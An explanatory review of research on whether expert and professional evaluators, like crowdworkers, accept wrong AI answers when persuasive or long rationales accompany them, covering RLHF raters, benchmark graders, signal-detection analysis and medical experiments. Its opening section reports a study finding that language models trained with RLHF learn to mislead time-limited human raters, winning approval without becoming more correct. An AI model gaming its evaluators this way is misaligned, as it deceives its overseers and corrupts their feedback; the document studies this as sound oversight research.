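# Do Experts and Professional Evaluators Accept Wrong AI Answers Because of Long Explanations?

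## What it would mean for the findings to transfer

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually give reasons for their answers. These reasons can sound convincing even when the answer is wrong, and researchers call accepting a wrong answer overreliance. Many experiments on overreliance use crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks online, usually without relevant training. They often find that a rationale (the text supporting an answer), especially a long one, makes people more willing to accept a wrong answer. But those who train and test AI systems also rely on expert graders, who have professional or academic training in the field they judge, and on professional annotators, who label or compare AI outputs as regular work. The findings from crowdworkers may apply to these two groups fully, partly or not at all.

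### Why a rater's mistake matters

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, developers train a second model to predict those ratings, and they then train the first model to produce outputs with higher predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three things that this procedure can confuse: whether an answer is correct, whether a rater with limited time approves it, and whether the second model predicts approval. Training directly optimizes only the predicted approval. If raters tend to approve confident arguments, the second model learns to predict that approval, and the first model can then earn higher predicted ratings by arguing better, even if its answers are no more correct.

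The study recruited 35 evaluators from the freelance platform Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, who had three minutes to judge the answer to each question about a long passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each computer program. After RLHF, approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points across three set-ups, while correctness barely changed. In one question-answering set-up, evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% after it. The models were small even for 2024, and the study compared models before and after training, so it does not isolate the effect of the rationale, but it does document how raters' mistakes can shape a model's behaviour.

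Evaluators' judgments are also used to measure how well AI models perform. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks from 44 occupations. Experts from the relevant occupation rank unlabelled pieces of work, and a model's score depends on how often its work ranks above a human professional's. The graders often weigh structure, style and format as well as correctness, and they agreed with one another 71% of the time. If a grader prefers a well-presented but wrong analysis, the model's score rises even though its work is no better. Google likewise said that its ratings of Gemini "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help to show how well its systems work, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*.

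### Who the evaluators are

A typical crowd study is short. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) paid 308 people on Prolific $3.75 each to answer eight factual questions with an AI response in view. The median session took about 15 minutes, and participants never learned whether an answer was right. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot sample had answered correctly, so most participants had little knowledge with which to check the AI's answer.

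In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowdworkers and trained experts rated the same supportive messages. The median agreement between them was only 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the crowdworkers systematically saw more empathy than the experts did.

An evaluator's time, pay and practice depend more on the job than on the evaluator's credentials. The graders in GDPval took over an hour for each comparison. The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a test of AI agents on freelance projects, asked evaluators to spend no more than 20 minutes on a project, or 30 when they compared two AI deliverables. The paper found these limits ample because the AI work often had glaring errors, and it predicts that grading will take longer as the work improves. Legal experts in *KoBLEX* (2025), a set of Korean legal questions, had an estimated 2.5 hours to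 revise or evaluate 80 items, which is under two minutes each. Contractors who rated Google's earlier chatbot Bard sometimes had three minutes for an answer, according to Bloomberg reporting in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.

Pay for crowdworkers and professional evaluators also overlaps. The crowdworkers in Kim and colleagues' study earned an average of $14.70 an hour. Google search raters at the contractor Appen earned $14 to $14.50 an hour for up to 29 hours a week, KQED reported in 2023. At the upper end, Uber recruited an AI-training contractor for a job at $150 an hour, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The form of payment may also matter. The financial valuation experts in *Precision Proactivity* (2025), who had a median of 18 years' experience, earned a fee per report, which gives a grader some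 reason to finish quickly.

The groups differ more clearly in how often they repeat the task. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, a worker in India describes comparing pairs of AI answers for about five hours a day over three days. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025), a long-running test of language models, spread each expert's annotation work over 30 to 60 days to limit fatigue. That much practice might teach evaluators where errors tend to occur, or it might lead them to approve answers out of habit, but neither effect could show up in eight questions without feedback.

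The "experts" and "crowdworkers" compared in a study may differ in knowledge, time, pay and practice all at once, so any difference in their results could have several causes. "Expert" is also a loose term. The expert annotators in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) were three postgraduate students of language processing, paid $30 an hour to validate an automated method for evaluating book summaries.

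An evaluator's ability to catch an error should depend on relative expertise, meaning how much they know about the particular item rather than what qualifications they hold. A cardiologist knows a great deal about heart rhythm but perhaps nothing about contract law. Google's contractors could at one time skip Gemini prompts that needed expertise they lacked. In December 2024 Engadget, drawing on documents that TechCrunch had seen, reported new instructions to stop skipping such prompts and to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand". Under those instructions, a rater with a doctorate may be a layperson for much of their work. *MRMR* (2025), a test of search across text and images, instead matched annotators to questions by academic major. The annotators saw an answer with an AI-generated explanation, were told that the explanation might be wrong, and judged from their own knowledge whether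 the answer was correct. That is close to the situation of interest here, although a person's major is only a rough guide to what they know about a single question.

Readers often can't determine annotators' relative expertise from published papers. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language processing. The papers gave some account of annotators' expertise for 86.5% of tasks but mentioned training for only 18.7%. Papers that used people to evaluate models left out recruitment, pay and training more often than papers that used people to build datasets.

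### Measuring the explanation effect

The explanation effect is the change in acceptance of wrong answers when a rationale accompanies the answer:

Explanation effect = P(accept | wrong, rationale) − P(accept | wrong, answer only)

The answer-only condition shows the same AI answer without its rationale. A study of length would instead use a short rationale as the baseline. Without a baseline, researchers cannot tell what the rationale contributed, because a high acceptance rate may reflect hard questions or general trust in AI.

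Correct answers need the same comparison, because a rationale can raise acceptance of wrong answers in two quite different ways. It may make correct and wrong answers harder to tell apart, or it may make everything look more acceptable. Signal detection theory, a framework that psychologists developed for decisions under uncertainty, keeps these apart. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who supervise AI. Let H be the share of correct answers that an evaluator accepts, F the share of wrong answers that the evaluator accepts, and Z the function that converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then:

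Discrimination: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

Acceptance threshold: c = −½ × (Z(H) + Z(F))

An evaluator with a higher d′ is better at separating correct answers from wrong ones, while a lower c means the evaluator accepts answers more readily, whether or not they are correct.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a rationale raises experts' acceptance of wrong answers from 20% to 30%. If their acceptance of correct answers rises from 70% to 80%, d′ stays at 1.37 while c falls from 0.16 to −0.16. The rationale has lowered their threshold for accepting answers without improving their ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. If acceptance of correct answers rises from 70% to 90%, d′ rises to 1.81, and the rationale has improved that ability even though they accept more errors. If acceptance of correct answers stays at 70%, d′ drops to 1.05. On a test set where half the answers are correct, accuracy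 starts at 75% and ends at 75%, 80% or 70% respectively, so a study that reports only accuracy would not show the change in threshold.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 Prolific participants judged whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. Compared with no AI help, an AI recommendation lowered their threshold, the evidence they needed before saying a theme was present, by 0.19. A recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Neither significantly changed their ability to discriminate between sets with and without the theme. This threshold differs from readiness to agree with the AI, so the figures illustrate the method better than they measure the effect of explanations.

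More detailed explanations can also make evaluators less likely to accept an answer. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations that came with more or less detailed explanations of how an assistant had chosen them. As the explanations grew more detailed, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. The models rejected at least 99% of wrong recommendations at every level of detail, so an analysis of those alone would have shown almost no effect. The result does not carry over to people, because the evaluators were language models and were always shown the evidence against each wrong recommendation.

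### Three meanings of "transfer"

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), an experiment in which crowdworkers annotated ambiguous material with suggestions from a language model, closes with the remark that crowdworkers may be particularly susceptible to such suggestions and that domain experts remain to be tested. A test of experts could settle any of three claims:

- Experts show the effect: a rationale makes them accept more wrong answers than they would accept from the answer alone.
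- Experts show the effect at the same size as crowdworkers.
- Experts accept as many wrong answers overall as crowdworkers do.

How often experts accept wrong answers and how much rationales sway them can vary independently. Experts might accept far fewer errors than crowdworkers because they know more, yet be swayed just as strongly by a rationale. Or they might ignore rationales and still accept many errors on questions beyond their expertise.

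The invented example below illustrates this with numbers for the experts above. The odds are the number of wrong answers accepted for each one rejected, and the odds ratio compares the odds with and without a rationale.

| Group | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | Wrong answers accepted, with rationale | Rise in percentage points | Ratio of the two rates | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
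| Crowdworkers | 40% | 60% | 20 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Experts | 20% | 30% | 10 | 1.5 | 1.71 |

Experts show the effect, and they accept fewer wrong answers overall. Whether the effect is as large for them as for the crowd depends on the scale. Their rise is half as large in percentage points, but the ratio of rates is identical, since both groups accept one and a half times as many errors as before. On the log-odds scale, the experts' shift is about two-thirds of the crowd's.

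The scale used to compare the groups should depend on the purpose of the comparison. For someone who runs a training pipeline, percentage points matter most because they show how many extra errors each group makes, which is 200 per thousand wrong answers for the crowd and 100 for the experts. For a claim about how persuadable people are, odds or the Z scale are fairer, since a group whose error rate starts near zero has little room to show a difference in points. Researchers commonly analyse yes-or-no judgments with logistic regression, which works in odds, so finding "no difference between groups" in such a model does not imply that the groups make the same number of extra errors.

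A small study can make experts look immune when its data don't show that they are. Suppose a study collects 100 independent judgments for each of the four percentages in the table and observes exactly those rates. The crowd's rise of 20 points would be statistically significant by the usual test. The experts' rise of 10 points would not, because its standard error is about 6 points. But the difference between the two rises, 10 points with a standard error of about 9, would not be significant either. To show that experts differ from the crowd, a study has to compare the two effects directly.

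Claims that expertise offers no protection need the same care. Benk and Miller found that participants with more task knowledge discriminated better but did not have a different threshold, and they conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. But their participants were laypeople who differed in how much they knew about word puzzles. Similar average thresholds also don't show that the AI shifted people's thresholds by similar amounts, which is what equal susceptibility would mean.

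### Taking advice and grading an answer

A radiologist who reads a scan and then sees an AI system's suggestion is taking advice, because the radiologist still makes the diagnosis and the AI's answer is one input. The same radiologist is grading when asked to mark an AI-written diagnosis right or wrong for a test. Most experiments with experts measure advice-taking, but the worry about training signals and test scores is about grading.

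*Beyond AI advice* (2026) sets out the arithmetic of advice for a person who has an answer already. Write p for the probability that the person is right alone, q for the probability that the AI is right, HR for the rate at which the person takes correct advice after a wrong answer, and FAR for the rate at which the person takes wrong advice after a correct one. Then:

Final accuracy = p × q + p × (1 − q) × (1 − FAR) + (1 − p) × q × HR

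Advice changes the outcome only where the person and the AI disagree. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021), for example, measures this change by recording whether people revise their first answer and how far they move it towards the advice, but a grader may never have had a first answer. Other advice studies, including that of Kim and colleagues, count how often the participant's final answer matches the AI's, and that count can include people who would have made the same mistake alone.

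The formula also shows why deferring to the AI can be sensible when taking advice but useless when grading. If a clinician is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, a clinician who takes every piece of advice ends up right 80% of the time. On such grounds, *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) proposes judging reliance by whether the AI had the better expected performance, not by whether it was correct in the particular case. That is a fair objection to calling every accepted error overreliance when people take advice. The objection is much weaker for grading, because a grader who accepts everything on the grounds that the AI is usually right provides no information about which answers are wrong.

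Advice studies could therefore understate or overstate how easily explanations sway graders. An expert who has already committed to a diagnosis can compare a persuasive rationale with it, and a grader who has no answer of their own may be easier to sway. But graders may also be harder to sway, because they lack a reason to defer that advice-takers have and they know their job is to find errors. The advice experiments most similar to grading are those in which experts see the AI's answer before forming their own and have no record of the AI's accuracy.

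## Laboratory experiments with crowdworkers

Crowdworkers are more likely to accept an AI answer when it comes with a rationale. The increase is clearest for correct answers. For wrong answers, it is usually smaller, and in some studies it is not statistically significant. There is less evidence that length itself matters, and that evidence concerns people's confidence in AI answers more than their decisions to accept them.

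### Making the rationale longer

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied explanation length directly in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 179 people on Prolific language models' answers to exam-style multiple-choice questions or to trivia questions. Each participant estimated the probability that each of 40 answers was correct.

The researchers showed participants model-written responses of three lengths. For the long version, they gave the models no instruction about length, and the median was between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model. For the short version, they asked for as few words as possible and got 24 to 34. For the shortest, about nine words long, they removed the rationale and left only a sentence with the answer and the model's stated certainty. They also varied the stated certainty, from "not sure" to "sure", which made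 nine versions in all. No participant saw the same question twice, and each version of a question went to roughly the same number of people.

Participants became more confident in the answers with each increase in rationale length, but they did not get better at spotting errors. The researchers report Bayes factors, which express how much better the data fit a real difference than no difference. For confidence, the factor was 25 for long over short rationales and above 100 for short rationales over none. They measured discrimination as the probability that a participant rated a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. It was 0.54 with long rationales and 0.57 with none, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 means the data fit no difference about four times better than a real one.

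The confidence averages combine correct and wrong answers. But participants' ability to tell them apart was close to guessing, so their confidence in wrong answers almost certainly rose too. It is less clear whether they would have accepted more wrong answers, because someone whose estimate moves from 60% to 70% may have been willing to accept the answer at 60%.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of word count. The models wrote each version from scratch, so the long rationales differ from the short ones in content. When the stated certainty was low, the model was prompted to explain why it was not sure, so extra words could add reasons for doubt. One short rationale printed in the paper begins with doubt about answer A and ends with the statement that the correct answer is D. The result is best read as the effect of the longer rationales that models write, which are also what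 graders see.

These participants had little knowledge of their own to check the text against. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right in 39% of those cases.

However, wording could help them. Steyvers and colleagues simulated an assistant that sounds sure only when the model's internal probability for its answer is high. To do this, they kept only the trials where the confidence of the wording matched that probability. Discrimination was between 0.65 and 0.69, compared with about 0.6 for the models' ordinary rationales. The researchers tuned the cut-offs on the same data, so the gain may be somewhat inflated.

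Another experiment varied both the length and the format of explanations. In Spillner, Ringe and colleagues' *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), 283 people on Prolific predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. They then saw an AI prediction and could change their minds. One group saw no explanation. The others saw which facts had driven the prediction, shown as highlighting in the data table, a bar chart or a longer written text. When the AI disagreed with a participant, the odds of switching to its answer were 6.5 times as high with the text as with no explanation, and 4.9 times as high with the bar chart. Highlighting made no clear difference.

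These results don't show that length caused the effect. A bar chart isn't long, yet its estimated effect was nearly as large, and the confidence interval for the text runs from 2 to almost 22. The researchers also ran the text and bar-chart groups in a later round, with a different model behind the predictions, and the analysis was exploratory. Still, the descriptive figures show that participants with no experience of AI were poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. When shown the text, they switched to the AI's answer in 76.7% of cases where it was right and they were wrong, and in 73.3% of cases where it was wrong and they were right.

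### Adding a rationale to an answer

More studies compare an answer that has a rationale with the same answer alone. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (Si et al., 2023) was an early example that used a fact-checking task. It had only 16 people per condition and found that rationales increased reliance on the AI, including on its wrong answers.

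Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with 308 people. Each participant saw eight answers, of which half were wrong, half came with a one-paragraph rationale, and half came with links to sources. When answers had no links, the rationale raised agreement with correct answers from 67.2% to 78.2% and agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%.

Participants agreed with wrong answers more often than with correct ones because the researchers had chosen hard questions from children's books of surprising facts. A wrong answer often matched what people would have guessed anyway, so agreement with wrong answers was already high before participants read the rationale and had less room to rise.

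The paper reports the 4.6-point increase on wrong answers as a raw difference, without testing it separately. Its standard error is about 3 points if the responses are treated as independent, so this increase alone could be due to chance. When links were present, the rationale raised agreement with wrong answers by 8.7 points, from 68.2% to 76.9%. The two increases average 6.7 points, with a standard error of about 2.4 points, which is reasonable evidence for a modest effect.

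Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave participants a reason to be careful. They recruited 125 high-school graduates on Prolific and paid them 25 cents for each correct judgment on top of a base fee of $3. Participants judged AI answers to eight science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, half of them answered wrongly. The researchers expected them to follow the reasoning but not to be able to solve most of the problems. Each group of 25 saw one of the following:

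- the answer only
- the answer with the model's full reasoning trace, the text it generated before answering
- the answer with a summary of that trace
- the answer with a post-hoc rationale, which another model wrote afterwards to defend it
- the answer with arguments for and against it.

Traces and post-hoc rationales increased acceptance of correct answers, but the paper's figures don't support the abstract's claim that they also increase acceptance of wrong ones. Participants accepted 54.2% of wrong answers in the answer-only group, 58.0% with a post-hoc rationale, 54.0% with a trace and 51.0% with a summary. Each figure is based on about 100 judgments, so the standard error of a difference is around 7 points, and the main text reports no significance tests. Acceptance of correct answers rose from 60.4% to 74.0% with a post-hoc rationale and 75.0% with a trace.

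The paper defines "false trust" as the share of wrong answers among those a participant judged correct. This differs from overreliance because it falls when people accept more correct answers, even if they accept just as many wrong ones. False trust was highest in the answer-only group, at 47.3%.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-powered evidence against a large effect of explanations on acceptance of wrong answers. In the experiment, 240 people on Prolific judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Acceptance of wrong advice went from 60.0% to 62.3%, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.515).

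Explanations may still have changed overreliance. The estimate is a 10% increase in the odds of accepting wrong advice, with a 95% interval from a 17% decrease to a 45% increase. Kim and colleagues' raw figures for rationales without links correspond to a 34% increase in the odds, which lies inside that interval. Mishra and colleagues warn against concluding from their result that explanations helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice, because the effect of explanations on acceptance did not differ detectably between the two.

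In the same experiment, some participants also saw separate AI assessments based on the car's photographs and on its specifications. This did increase overreliance, raising acceptance of wrong advice from 58.1% to 64.2%. When the two assessments agreed, the increase was from 62.5% to 75.0%, although the AI was no more accurate in those cases. Participants seem to have taken the agreement as confirmation.

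The three studies that report acceptance of both correct and wrong answers can be compared on discrimination (d′) and acceptance threshold (c). Each cell below gives the figure without a rationale, then with one. The d′ and c values are calculated from the published percentages using the standard formulas, and they are approximate because those percentages pool many people and questions.

| Comparison | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Discrimination (d′) | Threshold (c) |
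|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, no links | 78.2% → 82.8% | 67.2% → 78.2% | −0.33 → −0.17 | −0.61 → −0.86 |
| Kim and colleagues, with links | 68.2% → 76.9% | 73.4% → 79.9% | 0.15 → 0.10 | −0.55 → −0.79 |
| Palod and colleagues, post-hoc rationale | 54.2% → 58.0% | 60.4% → 74.0% | 0.16 → 0.44 | −0.18 → −0.42 |
| Palod and colleagues, full trace | 54.2% → 54.0% | 60.4% → 75.0% | 0.16 → 0.57 | −0.18 → −0.39 |
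| Palod and colleagues, summary of trace | 54.2% → 51.0% | 60.4% → 66.0% | 0.16 → 0.39 | −0.18 → −0.22 |
| Mishra and colleagues | 60.0% → 62.3% | 69.9% → 74.6% | 0.27 → 0.35 | −0.39 → −0.49 |

The threshold falls in every row, though only slightly for summaries. Discrimination is poor throughout, with no sign that rationales made it much worse, and it may have improved in the small study by Palod and colleagues. The length experiment fits this pattern, since confidence rose and discrimination stayed flat. Experts might therefore be affected mainly by becoming readier to accept answers. Their knowledge should improve discrimination, but it would not necessarily prevent the threshold from falling.

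### How closely people read

Steyvers and colleagues suspect that readers process explanations shallowly and treat length as a sign of quality. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. One said that the more explanation it gave, "the more I would be able to rely on it."

Some participants in the student-prediction task barely read the AI's output. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction inside one explanation, and 87% of those who saw it failed to follow it. Across all trials, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion in 44.8% of cases. The hidden instruction was a harsh test, though, because it appeared on the easiest item, where the AI agreed with every participant's first choice. People took about twice as long when the AI disagreed with them. A grader who hasn't yet formed a view of an answer has no disagreement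 with the AI to slow them down.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, however, participants agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the rationale contradicted itself, against 83.3% when it was consistent. Three of the 12 rationales for wrong answers contained contradictions. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. The contradictions arose by accident on particular questions, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. Kim and colleagues also caution that readers may miss contradictions in long or technical text.

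In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted flaws in some of the rationales given for AI judgments. Each of 800 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another platform for short paid tasks, saw one judgment, with its rationale, about whether the behaviour in an image and a short text was morally acceptable. The workers said whether the reasoning contained an error and how far they agreed with the verdict. They reported an error in 69.0% of rationales with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with invented details, but in only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of sound rationales.

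A confident tone made participants less likely to report an error. Across all rationales, including sound ones, they reported an error in 50.4% of hedged rationales, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. The researchers checked that changing the tone did not change the length. Agreement with the verdict hardly changed, at 3.70, 3.85 and 3.78 respectively on a seven-point scale. Confident wording may have made errors harder to see, or it may have made people more reluctant to report them, and the overall effect of tone doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Because the study had no answer-only condition, it doesn't show whether a flawed rationale is more persuasive than none.

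Participants who missed an error agreed with the verdict about as much as those who saw a sound rationale (4.08 against 4.21), while those who caught an error agreed less (3.30). But people who already liked the verdict may have looked less hard for errors. Park and colleagues also found that missing steps, the flaw readers most often overlook, were the most common flaw in rationales from six current models, so readers probably encounter them more than any other flaw.

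Giving readers links to check can offset the effect of a rationale. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links alone reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%. With both links and a rationale, agreement was 76.9%, close to the 78.2% with neither. Participants opened a link only about a quarter of the time when one was offered. When the AI was wrong, participants who opened a link ended up with the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so differences in how careful they were may account for part of that gap.

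Showing people arguments for and against an answer also looks promising. In the study by Palod and colleagues, participants who saw both sides accepted 46.9% of wrong answers, compared with 54.2% among those who saw only the answer. They also accepted more of the correct answers (67.7% compared with 60.4%). Each group had 25 people, so the difference on wrong answers could be due to chance.

### Who took part, and under what conditions

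All six experiments with published design details recruited participants through Prolific or Mechanical Turk, but these participants differed in how much they knew about their tasks. Mishra and colleagues required experience of buying or evaluating used cars, and excluded professional dealers and appraisers. Of the 283 people who predicted student outcomes, 108 were students themselves.

Steyvers and colleagues found no clear difference between people who rated their knowledge of a topic as high and those who rated it as low in how well they told correct AI answers from incorrect ones. This is weak evidence about experts, because the median participant expected to answer only 30% to 45% of questions correctly, depending on the topic. In the used-car experiment, participants who knew more about cars rejected wrong advice more often, but this does not show whether explanations sway knowledgeable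 people less.

Palod and colleagues come closer to measuring relative expertise because they asked participants how familiar they were with each problem. When participants said they knew the answer immediately, they judged 80.0% of AI answers correctly without a rationale and 76.9% with a post-hoc one. When they thought they could solve the problem given more time, the figures were 47.4% and 61.0%. Perhaps a rationale helps people with partial knowledge but not those who already know the answer. But these are accuracy figures from small subgroups, so they don't establish the effect of explanations.

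The working conditions also differ from those of many professional graders. Participants typically had about a minute for each item. Most were paid nothing extra for correct answers, so they gained nothing from the effort of checking a rationale. Vasconcelos and colleagues have varied that effort experimentally. People who never learn which answers were wrong also can't discover that an assistant is unreliable. The table lists these conditions. Where a study did not time individual items, the table gives an estimate of the time per item based on the length of the whole session or the hourly pay rate.

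| Study | Sample | Task | Time per item | Pay | Feedback | Was length varied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | 179 on Prolific in the length experiment | Rate the chance that an AI answer is correct | About 40 to 60 seconds | Flat, about $12 an hour | None described | Yes, in three steps |
| Kim and colleagues | 308 on Prolific | Answer factual questions with an AI response in view | 53 to 86 seconds on average | Flat, $3.75 | None | No, rationale present or absent |
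| Palod and colleagues | 125 high-school graduates on Prolific | Judge AI answers to exam problems | About 2.5 minutes | $3 plus up to $2 for accuracy | None described | No, type of rationale varied |
| Mishra and colleagues | 240 on Prolific, no car professionals | Judge used-car prices with AI advice | About 1 minute, at least 20 seconds | Flat, £2.50 | None | No, explanation present or absent |
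| Park and colleagues | 800 on Mechanical Turk | Find errors in an AI's moral reasoning | One item per person | $12 to $15 an hour | Not applicable | No, flaws and tone varied |
| Spillner and colleagues | 283 on Prolific | Predict student outcomes, then reconsider | Median 5.9 seconds for the final decision | Paid | None | Only together with format |

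## Experiments that compare experts with less expert people

Experts generally accept fewer wrong AI answers than less expert people do. It is harder to tell whether rationales sway them less, because few experiments include both groups and an answer-only condition. The largest such experiment, on skin disease, suggests that physicians respond to rationales differently from lay people, but its evidence about wrong answers is weak. A field experiment in which people screened proposals found similar effects in experts and non-experts.

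### Lay people and physicians judging skin disease

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with photographs of skin. In one, 623 lay people decided whether a spot was a melanoma or a harmless mole. In the other, 153 primary care physicians, with six years of practice on average, typed up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, most likely first. The researchers also gave 320 medical students the same task as the physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026, but the figures below come from the December 2025 preprint.

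Each participant judged 12 photographs with advice from an AI system that was right about 80% of the time. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence. Others saw a heatmap of the areas that influenced the prediction, a set of similar images, or a written rationale. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, wrote the rationales. The researchers gave it each prediction, right or wrong, and asked it to justify the prediction in bullet points, "as concise and short as possible". The experiment can therefore show the effect of a short rationale but not of a longer one.

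Some participants gave their own diagnosis before they saw the advice, and could then revise it. The changes in lay people's accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Form of advice | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Lay people had only two options, so anyone who answered wrongly when the AI was wrong had agreed with it. The drop in their accuracy therefore equals the rise in their acceptance of wrong AI answers. The written rationale added 6.5 points to that rise, close to the 6.7-point average in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

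One of the misleading rationales supported a prediction of melanoma for a harmless but irregular mole. It cited the mole's asymmetry ("the shape of one half does not match the other half"), which participants had just learned in a tutorial is one of the signs of melanoma. A layperson could check that the mole was asymmetrical, but would probably not know that harmless moles can be too.

After adjustment for participants' characteristics, a written rationale increased the loss when the AI was wrong by 6.2 points (p = 0.108) and the gain when it was right by 5.1 points (p = 0.183). Neither effect was statistically significant alone, but the two together were (p = 0.032). This is reasonable evidence that a rationale made lay people follow the AI more often whether or not it was right, which means it lowered their threshold for accepting the AI's answers.

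Physicians did not show this pattern. The next table gives the adjusted difference in accuracy between showing a written rationale and showing only a prediction, in percentage points with 95% intervals. Physicians' accuracy is based only on the diagnosis they listed first.

| Group | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people | +5.1 (−2.4 to 12.6) | −6.2 (−13.7 to 1.3) |
| Physicians | −10.0 (−22.1 to 2.1) | +2.8 (−9.3 to 14.9) |

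When the AI was wrong, physicians' accuracy barely changed with any form of advice, and Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to the AI's errors. But the interval for physicians in the last column includes a loss as large as the one estimated for lay people. The two groups' estimates differ by 9.0 points, with a 95% interval of about −5 to 23, calculated from the published intervals. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that rationales push physicians towards wrong answers less than they push lay people.

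The difference between the groups was clearer when the AI was right, with the rationale's effect 15.1 points lower among physicians than among lay people (interval about 1 to 29). Physicians may have been wary of the text, or they may have found faults in it and rejected a correct diagnosis because the justification was poor. This result is only suggestive, because the two groups did different tasks and this is one of several comparisons that the data allow.

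In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". The accuracy figures don't show that explanations helped physicians more than a bare prediction did. Across all cases, AI advice raised physicians' accuracy by 17.7 points with a written rationale and 25.8 points with a bare prediction, though the difference between the two could be due to chance. Physicians did judge better how far to trust their own answers when they had written rationales than when they had no AI. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written rationales and 0.08 with no AI. Among lay people who received wrong advice, written rationales weakened the link between confidence and accuracy. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) later tested several formats of written explanation on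 physicians.

### What the physicians' accuracy could not show

Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. Lay people were right 69.7% of the time on their easier task, so their accuracy could drop much further.

Much of the overreliance in the physicians' task also does not lower accuracy. A physician who replaces one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has accepted an error, but their accuracy does not change. If physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis in half of all cases, whatever they had thought at first, their accuracy would fall by less than 6 points. The same behaviour in the lay people's task would lower accuracy by about 35 points. Physicians may also have scored below 11.5% on the cases that the AI got wrong, in which case their accuracy could fall even less.

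The paper doesn't report how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis, which would be the direct measure. The physicians typed their diagnoses, so the study's data should include this information.

AI advice raised the share of cases with the right diagnosis in first place by 21.5 points, but it raised the share with the right diagnosis anywhere in the top three by 43.5 points. Physicians may often have added the AI's suggestion to their list without putting it first. If they did the same with wrong suggestions, their accuracy would not have suffered.

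Physicians also made limited use of good advice. Copying the AI every time would have been right in about 79% of cases, while the physicians' first diagnosis was right in about 33%, even with the AI's help. They may simply have been reluctant to accept anything from the AI, and a grader with the same reluctance would mark many correct answers as wrong.

These physicians were also not specialists in skin disease, and they had relatively little expertise with these photographs. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports an eye-tracking study in which 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma with AI support. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to cases with and without melanoma, was 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added (p = 0.013). With explanations, 34 of them did better and 20 did worse. Because the average includes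 both cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong, it could rise even if dermatologists accepted more of the AI's errors.

The medical students are a fairer comparison group because they did the same task as the physicians. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they were wrong in every case where the AI was wrong, and right only where the AI was right. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (p = 0.037), and 7.3 points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease (p = 0.005). The share also fell by 4.4 percentage points with each extra point scored on a short test of reasoning puzzles (p < 0.001).

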